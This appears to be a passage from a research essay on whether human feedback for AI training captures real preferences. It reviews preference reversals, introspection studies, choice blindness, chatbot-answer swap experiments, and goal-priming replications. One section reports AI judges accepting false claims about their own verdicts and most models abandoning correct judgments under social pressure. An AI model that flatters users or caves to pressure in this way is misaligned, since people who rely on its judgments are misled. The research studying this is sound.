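The ratings and comparisons also came from different groups of 13 people, so the mismatches between them don't show individuals reversing their own preferences. Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the mismatch. The team found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparison and the combined verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons is about 63%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second uses combined verdicts on both sides. Still, it is hard to tell from the human data how much of the disagreement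 the method itself caused.

A test using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 avoids that problem because the same model gave both ratings and comparisons. The two methods matched for 42% of about 42,000 pairs and gave opposite winners for 8.9%. The method can therefore matter even when the judge stays the same, but this is evidence about an older language model, not about people.

Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators to explain some of their judgments. For one pair of answers, annotators who compared the two preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers marked the denser one down. But they also describe cases where raters favoured dense answers and people making comparisons cared more about accuracy. Researchers could predict which way preferences would reverse with bets, but there seems to be no equally simple rule for chatbot answers.

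Whether people rated answers or compared them affected which version of a chatbot looked better. Researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. When people compared the chatbot's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the chatbot won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated each answer separately, the gain over using no reward model was 5 percentage points with the model trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared.

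According to Lambert, developers who train on comparisons usually keep ratings separate. This avoids mixing the two kinds of data, but it doesn't show that comparisons are the better guide to people's preferences. Users usually see one answer at a time, which is closer to how people see answers when rating them than when comparing them.

### Whether there is a preference to learn

These findings suggest an argument against the idea that human feedback reveals preferences that already exist:

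1. If a person's preference doesn't depend on how anyone asks about it, different fair methods should give the same ranking, apart from random error.
2. For some options, fair methods give different rankings, and the differences are too lopsided to be random error.
3. No single method has a better claim than the others to show the person's real ranking.
4. So for those options, the person has no method-free preference for an AI system to learn.

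The claim that no method is better is the easiest to dispute. When people priced the long shot too high, their choices between the bet and cash contradicted the price but seldom contradicted each other, which makes pricing look unreliable. But Slovic warns that calling the long shot overpriced doesn't establish that the choices reveal true preferences. In the road safety problem, someone who thinks saving lives should come first will trust the choices, while someone who worries about what else the money could do may trust the numbers people filled in. Deciding which method is right would therefore require a view about the values the researchers wanted to measure.

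The argument also applies to only some options. The researchers matched the bets in expected value, so a small change in weights could reverse their order. Almost anyone would choose a sure $16 over a sure $4 and give it a higher price. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the raters' scores were further apart for pairs where both methods picked the same winner. When one answer is clearly better, a developer can probably learn the same thing by asking either way.

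Experience might also remove the problem. Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Reversals persisted when people traded bets in one experimental market, but Slovic credits two later teams with eliminating them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that one of those studies, Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), reduced reversals.

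Even if conflicts between people's prices and choices disappeared completely, the result would be hard to interpret. A person who loses money whenever her prices and choices conflict has a reason to make them consistent, whether or not she learns anything about what she wants. She might have built a consistent preference during the experiment instead of discovering one. Annotators also rarely get this kind of practice, because they mark answers without facing the consequences.

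A constructed preference can still be informative. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with buying prices, people's choices depended on how much each bet could lose but not on how much it could win, while their prices depended on the possible win but not the possible loss. People presumably care about both, and a researcher who collected only choices or only prices would have missed one of them. But Ghafouri and colleagues warn that what a constructed preference reveals may not generalize well to new contexts.

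With both methods, people value a bet more when the probability of winning is higher or the prize is larger. But the methods give different values for α, the rate in Kim and colleagues' formula at which people trade probability for prize size. Developers probably already know that accuracy and kindness are both good. They need annotators to tell them how much of one people would give up for the other, and the answer may depend on how developers ask.

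## Whether people know what they want and why

Suppose the woman comparing apartments decides she wants the one closer to work. She might still not know how strongly she wants it, or how much extra rent she would pay to avoid the longer commute. She could also be wrong about why she wants it. She thinks the commute is the reason, but perhaps she prefers that apartment because she saw it on a sunny afternoon and the larger one in the rain.

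The annotators who built NVIDIA's dataset picked the better of two replies, scored how much better it was, and explained their choice. There is good evidence that people can be badly wrong about what caused their choices, but much weaker evidence that they don't know what they want.

### Inferring our own desires

A man who wants a cup of tea seems to have introspective access to his desire, meaning that he knows about it without inferring it from his behaviour, such as filling the kettle.

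Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that people lack this access to many of their desires. They were writing about a hypothetical AI, far more capable than humans, that takes the goals its designers give it literally. If its goal were to minimize human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. The designers would therefore have to specify human values very precisely, and Muehlhauser and Helm thought that poor self-knowledge makes this difficult. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

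1. People learn about their own desires as they learn about other people's, by inference.
2. These inferences are often wrong.
3. Many motives operate unconsciously, so people can't correct the mistakes by looking inward.
4. People also misidentify the causes of their moral judgments, so they know their moral values no better than their other desires.
5. So what people want and value is hard to specify.

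Some of the evidence came from a patient whose brain hemispheres were disconnected. Researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere only, and he got up and walked away. When they asked why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word, and said he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm cite findings that people make different moral judgments when they smell fresh bread, when a room contains a foul smell too faint to notice, or when they feel clean.

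Inferred beliefs can be reliable. A doctor infers an infection from a blood test and is usually right. The argument therefore depends on people often being wrong about their desires, and most of this evidence is about whether they know what causes their attitudes. Someone in a room with a faint foul smell may judge a stranger too harshly without knowing why, yet she can report accurately that she disapproves of him. Her report may still be a poor guide to her values, because she might no longer disapprove once she learned about the smell.

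The patient comes closer to misreporting a desire, since he said he wanted a drink that he may not have wanted. But the half of his brain that answered was disconnected from the half that read the instruction, and most people's brains aren't divided this way.

### Mistaken reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, such as judging and choosing. People sometimes don't notice what influenced them or how they responded, and even when they notice both, they may not be aware of the connection.

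In a well-known experiment, shoppers looked at four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts that none of them mentioned position. They explained their choices by differences they thought they had seen. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

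The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choices, but it is less clear that they were wrong about what they wanted. They presumably wanted good stockings, had no reason to prefer any of the four pairs, and picked one because someone asked them to. Even their explanations may have been partly right. A shopper might have found the last pair in the row smoother and picked it for that reason. She would then have reported her impression correctly without knowing that the pair's position had caused it.

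More careful introspection wouldn't have helped the shopper discover the effect of position, because she would have needed to know what she would have picked if the pairs had been in a different order. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect only by comparing the choices of many shoppers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), which revisits the experiment, similarly argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

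Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices with everyday theories about what usually influences such choices. As evidence, they pointed out that outside observers often give the same explanations as the participants. But the explanations could also match because they are correct. If a man says he took an umbrella because it was raining, an observer would probably guess the same. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) questions the use of this similarity as evidence and criticizes their review as selective. It adds that some of the results could reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters expected.

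The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a verbal report depends on what people are asked to report. They thought people can report their current thoughts fairly accurately. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 can say aloud that six sevens are 42 and that she is carrying the four. If an experimenter later asks why she started with the seven, she may have had no reason in mind and have to come up with a plausible one. Ericsson and Simon thought many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson described came from asking people for information they had never attended to.

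An annotator who thinks aloud can probably tell a developer that she noticed a wrong date or lost interest halfway through a reply. She is less reliable about whether she favours long replies in general. A developer could learn more about that by checking how often she picks the longer of two otherwise similar replies.

### Swapped photographs

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that they have been given an option they did not choose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed each participant photographs of two women for a few seconds and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, handed over the chosen one, and asked the participant to explain the choice. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight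 of hand to give the participant the other photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many of those who missed a swap then explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a participant who chose a woman with a solemn expression and then praised the other woman's smile.

Later experiments applied the method to questions people care about more. In one, participants gave their views on moral issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants noticed a third to a half of the reversals, but some defended the opposite of what they had just said. People may miss fewer swaps when they have firmer views, although the materials also differed in other ways. In another experiment, researchers reversed participants' answers to political questions, and the participants' voting intentions shifted. In a third,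 people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it later. A 2025 study found the effect in religious attitudes too.

Johansson and Hall worked on all four of these later studies, so the studies are not independent confirmation, though other groups have since used the method. The changes in later choices also fit the idea that people construct preferences, since someone who believes she chose a face and has just explained its appeal now has a reason to like it.

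### Swapped chatbot answers

Wu adapted the method to the kind of comparison used in RLHF. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant picked the better answer from each of 20 pairs of chatbot answers, drawn at random from 300 pairs in Anthropic's dataset. For half of the pairs, Wu then showed the participant a new page with a single answer, under a heading that identified it as their selection, and asked for a written justification. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one the participant had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or the letters A and B, so participants had to rely on memory to notice the swap.

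Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Eleven people accounted for all 18 objections, while the other 39 never objected. Language models then sorted the justifications by which answer they seemed to describe:

| Justification | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the answer the participant chose | 69 | Praises details about Columbus's plans that only the chosen answer contained |
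| Describes the swapped answer | 42 | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped answer contained |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications that describe the swapped answer are the clearest cases of choice blindness. One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other answer in its place, which described Lucifer itself as a planet. She called it specific and accurate, and praised it for saying that the object was the brightest in the sky after the sun and moon.

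But a larger group of 69 people described the answer they had chosen. Some may have written from memory without rereading the page. Those people missed the swap, but they seem to have remembered something about their actual choice, and the reason they gave may have been correct. Counting them among the 91% who missed the swap may make people seem to know less about their own choices than they did.

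The standard for noticing was also strict. A participant who called the swapped answer poor but didn't say it was the wrong one counted as having missed the swap.

### What a missed swap shows

Weak preferences could explain many of the missed swaps. Someone who slightly prefers one of two mediocre answers has little reason to remember which one she picked. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of the pairs may have been close. But the low agreement could also come from people with firm preferences who disagree with each other. Asking participants how much better their chosen answer was before showing them the swap would help separate the two explanations.

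Poor memory is another possibility. By the time the page changed, a participant had read two unfamiliar texts on the same topic, and people often forget which of two similar texts contained a particular sentence. A participant who forgot which answer she had picked a moment earlier may still have known what she preferred when she picked it.

Some participants were probably not paying much attention. They were paid to write ten justifications, and they could write comments like "Good response. I like it" without rereading the answer. Their choices would be poor evidence of what they wanted if they had been equally inattentive when choosing, but the missed swaps alone don't show that they were.

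Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In a questionnaire after the task, nine participants who had never objected described what had happened. They may have said nothing earlier because they blamed a software error or worried that complaining would delay their pay. The questionnaire could also have made them suspicious. Wu mentions recent research on people's pupils suggesting that some participants in such experiments register a swap without reporting it.

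The remaining explanation, a lack of introspective access, best fits the people who praised features of the swapped answer as reasons for having chosen it. They apparently couldn't tell the reasons that had led to their choice from reasons that fit the answer on the screen. They didn't know why they had chosen, but this doesn't show that they had misjudged which answer they preferred when both were in front of them.

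Wu swapped the answers only after participants had chosen. In ordinary annotation, the software saves the choice and nobody swaps the answers afterwards, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong. Wu acknowledges that the rate could be different for professional annotators, who often see both answers throughout and don't have to write justifications.

### Telling an AI judge it chose the other answer

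Developers who distrust human annotators might turn to AI judges, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each judged 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. In one condition, the next message calmly congratulated the model on choosing the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the fifteen models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

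The models had an advantage over the human participants because the conversation still contained both answers and the model's own verdict. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, without an explanation, four of them became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but an increase that large isn't typical, since six models still caught nearly all the false claims.

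Social pressure had a greater effect. In another condition, the message correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which Wu ran this condition correctly, the median model switched answers 91.4% of the time. Wu didn't put the human participants under similar pressure, so this result doesn't show that AI judges are less reliable than people. Automated judges also usually give their verdicts without anyone arguing with them. Some of the models were small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer judges might behave differently.

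### Swapped labels in training

Wu tested how much wrong labels would matter by training reward models on about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. He used two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and measured each one's average reward gap between the answers annotators had chosen and those they had rejected. The gap halved when he swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

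Developers could easily miss this if they check only how often a reward model agrees with the original labels. For the smaller model, agreement fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

But a smaller gap isn't necessarily a serious problem. Randomly swapping labels shrinks the gap between two answers, as random marks do, but it doesn't reverse their expected order as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped.

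In real training with 10% of the labels swapped, about 11% of the test pairs changed order compared with the model trained on the original labels. Most of these changes cancelled out. Agreement with the original labels fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of the test pairs must have gone from matching their original label to contradicting it, and about 5% the other way.

Swapping labels had a larger effect when the two answers were close. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model reversed 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. He argues that this matters because people are most likely to miss swaps when their preferences are weak. But someone who barely prefers A to B would mark B perhaps half the time, whereas Wu reversed the labels on all of these pairs. His test is closer to a case where annotators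 consistently choose the wrong answer on close pairs, as they might if they all followed a misleading cue.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to each of 200 requests, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were swapped, the reward model's picks were no better than random, as expected, because the labels then contained no information about which answer people preferred. Its top score still rose with the number of answers, but so would the top score of a model that scored answers at random, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of two. Its rankings weren't quite random, though, because it tended to score longer answers higher.

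These experiments show how wrong labels would affect small reward models, but not how many labels are wrong. To connect the experiments to the swaps that people missed, a researcher would have to find out how often annotators choose an answer they wouldn't choose again, and whether their mistakes tend to favor the same kinds of answers.

### Finding out what one wants

Byrne argues in *Knowing What I Want* that people usually find out what they want by thinking about their options, without needing to look inside themselves. For example, if a friend asks him whether he wants Indian food or sushi, he thinks about the food, the décor and the trip across town. The Indian restaurant seems best, so he says he wants to go there.

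Byrne first considers the rule that you should believe you want the best option. It fails because he might also want sushi when he thinks the Indian restaurant is slightly better, and following the rule, he would miss that desire. And the best option may be one he doesn't want at all, such as a dull dinner with someone who would take offence if he cancelled. Byrne instead proposes that you should believe you want to do something if it is desirable, meaning that it has attractive qualities, such as being pleasant.

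The rule works because people tend to want what they think is desirable, even when they are wrong about its merits. It can't be used to find out what other people want. A colleague who doesn't know about a coming traffic jam might not want to walk three miles to work, even if walking would be an excellent idea. Byrne therefore thinks people can know their own desires in a way they can't know other people's, without any special inner sense. He also thinks this knowledge is usually more secure than their knowledge of what others want. For example, a man who says he wants tea will generally drink it and look satisfied. Byrne is less sure about larger ambitions, such as wanting to run a company.

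Byrne's hard case is a man lying miserably on the sofa on a sunny day. The man knows that a bike ride would cheer him up, so cycling is desirable, but he doesn't want to go. If he followed the rule, he would wrongly conclude that he does. Byrne replies that the man can tell the rule doesn't apply, because he knows that he intends to stay on the sofa and that staying there has nothing to recommend it, so nothing would be stopping him if he wanted to go cycling.

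That is a reasonable answer, but it puts the man closer to the position of an outside observer. A friend who knew he could easily get up and had no good reason to stay might draw the same conclusion. Someone answering a survey may also lack these clues. If the survey asks whether she wants to exercise more, she may sincerely say yes because she sees that exercise is desirable, even though she has no desire to do it.

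In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) is more interested in desires that take work to discover. Her example is Katherine, who is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She isn't sure whether she wants a second child. Over time she notices that she lingers over memories of holding a newborn and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She infers a desire that would explain these thoughts and feelings, tells herself "I think I want another child", and waits to see whether the answer sticks.

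Lawlor thinks an answer has probably stuck when it explains why these thoughts keep returning and then changes them. Katherine might stop asking whether she wants another child and start imagining how she and her family would manage.

But people can also keep believing a wrong answer. Lawlor notes that some people find uncertainty so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they give and try to live by it. Katherine might announce that she wants a second child, feel relieved that the matter is settled, and never notice that her fantasies are all about her son as a baby. She might actually want to relive his early childhood. Feeling certain doesn't guarantee that she has identified the right desire.

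Lawlor agrees with Muehlhauser and Helm that people often infer their desires and can be wrong. But people have evidence about their own desires that nobody else can observe, including their memories and the scenes they imagine. They can therefore know their desires better than others do, even when they know them by inference.

### Reporting how strongly one wants something

Researchers can test people's reports of how strongly they want something by comparing those reports with their choices. In *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other* (Carlson, Yu and Crockett, 2020), 71 people chose between earning money for themselves and earning it for a charity, and reported how strongly they wanted each. Their reports tracked estimates the researchers calculated from their choices, and participants were highly confident in their reports.

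A poster by the same researchers, *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, gives more detail. Participants made 52 choices between money for themselves and money for the Red Cross, and another 52 between two kinds of gift card. They reported the strength of their preference by adjusting a bar with two colours, one for each reward. For the charity choices, the researchers used this formula:

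difference in value = s − αc

Here s is the amount the participant would receive, c is the amount the charity would receive, and α is how much a dollar for the charity is worth to the participant compared with a dollar for herself. Suppose she can have $2 or give the charity $5. If α is 0.5, s − αc is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so she should choose the charity. If α is 0.2, it is 2 − 1 = 1, so she should keep the money. The researchers found the α that best fitted each person's choices.

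The correlations between the reports and the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, where 1 would mean that both ranked the participants in the same order. The poster's results come from 67 participants, 30 of whom also reported their preferences before making any choices. Those early reports were about as accurate as those made after the choices, so people weren't simply remembering what they had just chosen.

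However, people may have made choices that matched their early reports because they had just given those reports. The correlations show only that people who reported a stronger desire to help the charity tended to give up more for it. If everyone exaggerated their generosity by the same amount, the correlations would be just as high.

Two of the same researchers later worked on a larger test, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, each described in a table of nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, then rated how much they had cared about each feature. In a second version, participants chose between films and later had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. The team used each person's choices to calculate how much weight they had actually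 given each feature.

The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the calculated ones was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Some people had an easy task because they chose by a single feature. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The team had also asked 147 decision researchers to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

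People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, for example whether they had considered the exact size of each home or just which was larger. Only 35% to 47% identified their whole method correctly, though about 17% would have done so by guessing. Accuracy varied between people from almost perfect to worse than chance.

The team also tested the claim that we know our own desires only in the same way we know other people's. They showed new participants all of another person's choices and paid them for correctly judging how much weight that person had given each feature. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films than those of the people who had made the choices. So people knew something about their preferences that an observer couldn't learn from the same choices.

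People could have had this advantage without direct introspection. Someone might remember hating a previous home with a tiny kitchen and infer that kitchens matter to her. Morris and colleagues think such memories are unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Inference from private thoughts and feelings, like Katherine's, could also give people an advantage over observers.

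Farber (2026), in a college thesis, found much less self-knowledge about food. He had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine factors, then rank those factors by how much they mattered to them. The factor they ranked first matched the top factor inferred from their choices for only 12.9% of them, when random guessing would give about 11%. But 27 choices may be too few to identify a person's most important factor. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that measuring the weights accurately took a large number of choices.

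The studies of homes and films probably made it easier for participants to know what drove their choices, because they saw tables that named every feature and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Annotators comparing chatbot answers get no such table. They may know that they care about accuracy, but not that a confident tone made one answer seem more accurate. Their reports of what they care about could then be sincere and roughly correct, even though something they never noticed decided many of their choices.

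The results weaken Muehlhauser and Helm's claim that people know their own desires only as an observer would. But Muehlhauser and Helm also base their conclusion on brain research, which they argue shows that people's values are complicated and change with the situation. A woman might know exactly how much she cares about space and commuting time in this month's apartments and still struggle to write a rule for choosing every home she could ever live in. An AI that took her rule literally would follow it even in cases she hadn't thought of.

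## Goals activated without awareness

Muehlhauser and Helm also claimed that many motives operate unconsciously, so people can't find them by looking inward. Experiments on goal priming seem to support this. Researchers expose people to words or other cues that suggest a goal, usually during a seemingly unrelated task, then watch whether they start pursuing the goal. If they do, but don't mention the goal when asked, their verbal reports leave out something that guides their behaviour. But many attempts to repeat priming experiments have failed, and psychologists disagree about whether the effect exists.

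### From related words to actions

People recognize the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen "nurse" than if they have just seen "cat". Psychologists call this semantic priming. Their explanation is that related ideas are linked in memory, so seeing "nurse" partly activates "doctor". The dispute over goal priming does not cast doubt on this effect.

Weingarten, Chen and colleagues recount in *From Primed Concepts to Action* (2016) how researchers extended the idea of priming from words to judgments and then to actions. In a 1977 experiment, participants memorized a few words for good or bad traits, then read about a man called Donald who sought out excitement. Those who had memorized words for good traits thought better of him. In 1996, John Bargh and two colleagues asked 34 students to unscramble sentences containing rude, polite or neutral words. The students then went to find the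 experimenter, who was busy chatting. Those who had read the rude words were more likely to interrupt.

Reading about rudeness might make people more likely to interrupt someone, even if they have no goal of being rude. The reading might bring the idea of rudeness to mind, which then makes a matching action more likely, much as people copy each other's gestures without meaning to. Goal priming is the stronger claim that the cue activates a goal, which then guides action as a consciously chosen goal would.

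If a word activates a goal, its effect should depend on how much the person values the outcome. Weingarten and colleagues cite findings that naming a drink affects how much people drink only if they are thirsty. The effect should also last, because a goal should stay active, or even strengthen, until the person satisfies it, while an idea that merely comes to mind fades within minutes. In one set of consumer studies, words about thrift or prestige had a stronger effect on choices after eight minutes than after three. People with an active goal should also keep going despite obstacles and return to the task after an interruption.

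### Achievement words and a fishing game

*The Automated Will* (Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues, 2001) reports five experiments designed to activate a goal of performing well or of cooperating. To activate the performance goal, the researchers asked students to search a grid of letters for words such as "win", "achieve" and "strive", while a control group searched for neutral words. Both groups then solved more word searches, and the students who had looked for achievement words found more words than the control group.

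The researchers hid words such as "helpful" and "support" in the puzzle to prime cooperation. Participants then played a game as fishermen sharing a lake. They could keep their catch or return fish to the lake, where the fish would multiply and benefit everyone. Those who had seen the cooperation words returned more fish.

In other experiments, primed participants kept working longer on word tasks and were more likely to return to one after an interruption, even though they could have looked at cartoons instead. Merely having the word "achieve" in mind would have given them little reason to turn down the cartoons. Gollwitzer and Bargh later argued in *Automaticity in Goal Pursuit* that unconscious goals are especially good at keeping people on task.

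The achievement words were verbs and the neutral words were nouns, so part of speech might have mattered more than meaning. A later online experiment with 212 people varied part of speech and meaning separately and still found an effect of achievement words.

To check awareness, the researchers questioned participants afterwards. Bar-Anan, Wilson and Hassin (2010) write in *Inaccurate self-knowledge formation as a result of automatic behavior* that participants usually don't connect the puzzle with what they did later and don't report pursuing the goal more than the control group does. In several similar experiments by other teams, primed participants didn't report a stronger desire for the goal either.

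That last finding matters most for verbal reports, because people can report a desire accurately without knowing what caused it. Their reports fail only if they deny wanting something while behaving as if they want it.

*The Addict in Us all* describes experiments in which Henk Aarts and Ruud Custers paired a goal with something pleasant, too briefly for participants to notice. Participants then reported wanting the goal more, and in later studies they also acted as if they did.

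### Choosing for one reason and giving another

Bar-Anan and colleagues tested how people explain choices influenced by a goal they haven't noticed. They give the example of a student who volunteers to tutor her classmates partly to feel smarter than them. If she doesn't realize this, she may conclude that she simply likes helping people.

In two of their four studies, male students read a story about a night at a pub. In one version, the main character walks a woman home and asks if he can come in. In the other, he watches people dance. The romantic version suggests a goal through another person's behaviour, a method called goal contagion. Each student then considered two online tutors, Jessica and Jason. One offered tips for improving attention and the other advice on preventing common illnesses, and the researchers varied who taught which.

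Before the student could enter a choice, the program appeared to crash. The researchers staged the crash so that he would decide without having to tell anyone, which gave him less reason to invent a respectable motive. He then rated his interest in each topic before saying which session he had preferred.

Men who had read the romantic version preferred Jessica's session more strongly than the control group did, and said they were more interested in whatever topic she taught. In the first study, they rated her topic 1.14 points higher than Jason's on average, while the control group rated it 0.13 points lower. Nearly all the men gave the topic as the only reason for their preference. The two groups gave similar answers when asked how motivated they were to seek a romantic or sexual relationship.

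The other two studies used different goals:

| Primed goal | Participants | Option that fitted the goal | Primed vs control | What primed participants came to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance, first study | 62 men | The woman's tutoring session | 5.8 vs 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 8 | Interest in her topic |
| Romance, second study | 70 men | The woman's tutoring session | 6.0 vs 5.1 on the same scale | Interest in her topic |
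| Helping | 76 students | A word game that helped the researchers | 61% vs 38% chose it | Liking for that type of game |
| Earning money | 127 students | A trivia game with banknotes in its picture | 60% vs 45% chose it | Liking or disliking challenges |

Men might hide a romantic motive out of embarrassment, but people have little reason to hide a wish to help. In a follow-up survey, students from the same population said that choosing a game in order to help would hardly embarrass them. Yet no participant in the helping study mentioned helping when explaining their choice in their own words, and primed participants reported no stronger desire to help than the control group did.

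In the money study, the researchers waited until participants had picked a trivia game before telling them that it was challenging or that it was easy, so this information could not have affected their choice. But primed participants who learned that their game was challenging later rated their liking for challenges at 6.7 out of 9, compared with 5.6 for those who learned that it was easy. They were also more likely to choose tips about pursuing challenges over tips about making and saving money, by 59% to 24%. In the control group, 47% and 46% chose the tips about challenges.

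If these results are right, people can be wrong about why they made a choice and then act on that mistaken belief. A student who picked a game because of the banknotes might decide that she likes challenges, say so in a survey, and choose something difficult the next time. Her later choice would seem to confirm her survey answer.

But the statistical evidence is weak. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the prime had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The four p-values for the prime's effect on choices range from about 0.04 to 0.085. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, we would expect about two of the four p-values to be below 0.01. If that chance was much lower, it would be somewhat unlikely for all four to fall below the threshold or this close to it.

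The evidence that participants misread their own motives has a similar weakness. Men who preferred the woman's session might have liked her topic more because they had chosen it, whether or not they were primed. Among the men who preferred her session, those who were primed rated her topic more highly than the others, but the difference wasn't significant in either study. Bar-Anan and colleagues point out that this comparison included few participants and that the pattern recurred across their studies.

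The studies also cannot establish that the prime left people's reported desires unchanged. The first romance study had about 30 men in each group, too few to rule out an increase of roughly one point on the nine-point scale for romantic motivation. Relative to the variation between people, that increase would be nearly as large as the effect on their choices. Bar-Anan and colleagues add that participants may have been briefly aware of the goal and forgotten it before anyone asked, or may have known that it mattered but not how much.

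### What the combined studies found

Priming had become a large field by the time of these experiments, and it soon became controversial. In 2012, after several replications had failed and some researchers had been exposed for fraud, Daniel Kahneman warned priming researchers by email that their field was "the poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research". Bargh replied that the way to settle the question was to combine all the studies.

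In 2016, Weingarten and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. They gathered 352 effects from 133 studies in which participants were primed by coming across words connected with an action or a goal. Because the studies measured different things, they compared them using the effect size d, which is the difference between the average results of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If d is 0.5, the average primed participant scores half a standard deviation above the average person in the control group.

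The average effect was about 0.33. It was larger when people valued the primed goal or action more, as goal theory predicts. There was also some evidence that the effects of goals persisted over time. The team included unpublished studies and estimated that a tendency to publish positive results had inflated the average only slightly.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 862 effects from 351 studies and found a combined effect of d = 0.37. They also compared words that name an action, such as "go", with words that only suggest one, as "church" suggests religion. The effect was about the same for both kinds of word, and adjusting for possible bias changed it little. They concluded that the priming effect is real.

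Even if both averages are right, they don't show whether people could have reported the goals behind their behaviour. Weingarten and colleagues wanted to know whether primes change what people do, so they left out measures of intentions and attitudes.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments modelled on those in *The Automated Will*, which had reported that achievement words improve performance. Neither experiment showed the effect. Other researchers had by then cited *The Automated Will* more than 1,100 times.

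Engeser and Baumann (2014), however, list three studies as successful replications of the achievement result, including one of Engeser's own. More data alone may not settle the disagreement between these three successes and the two failures, because it also matters how closely each study follows the original. A close replication follows the original methods as nearly as possible. If researchers change the words, the task or the measure, a positive result may be encouraging, but a negative one is easy to blame on the changes and leave unpublished.

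Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, therefore counted only close replications. They covered social priming in general, meaning any effect of incidental cues on people's thoughts, attitudes or behaviour, so many of the experiments did not involve goals. They found 70 replications of 49 published findings, with about 30,000 participants in total, compared with about 3,000 in the original studies. They split the replications by whether the team included anyone who had worked on the original:

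| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

If none of the 52 independent experiments had a real effect to detect, chance would produce about one significant result in the predicted direction, and none about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore about what one would expect if the effects didn't exist. The plausible range for the average effect in the independent experiments is about −0.03 to 0.03, well below the 0.33 and 0.37 in the meta-analyses.

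The original authors might have succeeded because they knew how to run the experiments properly, or because they had more reason to want a positive result and more freedom to report the analysis that gave one. Two other patterns favour the second explanation. Twenty-seven of the replications were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded how they would run and analyse the study before they saw the data. One of these was significant in the original direction, compared with 11 of the other 43. The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants compared with 132 for the rest, whereas a real effect should be easier to detect in a larger sample.

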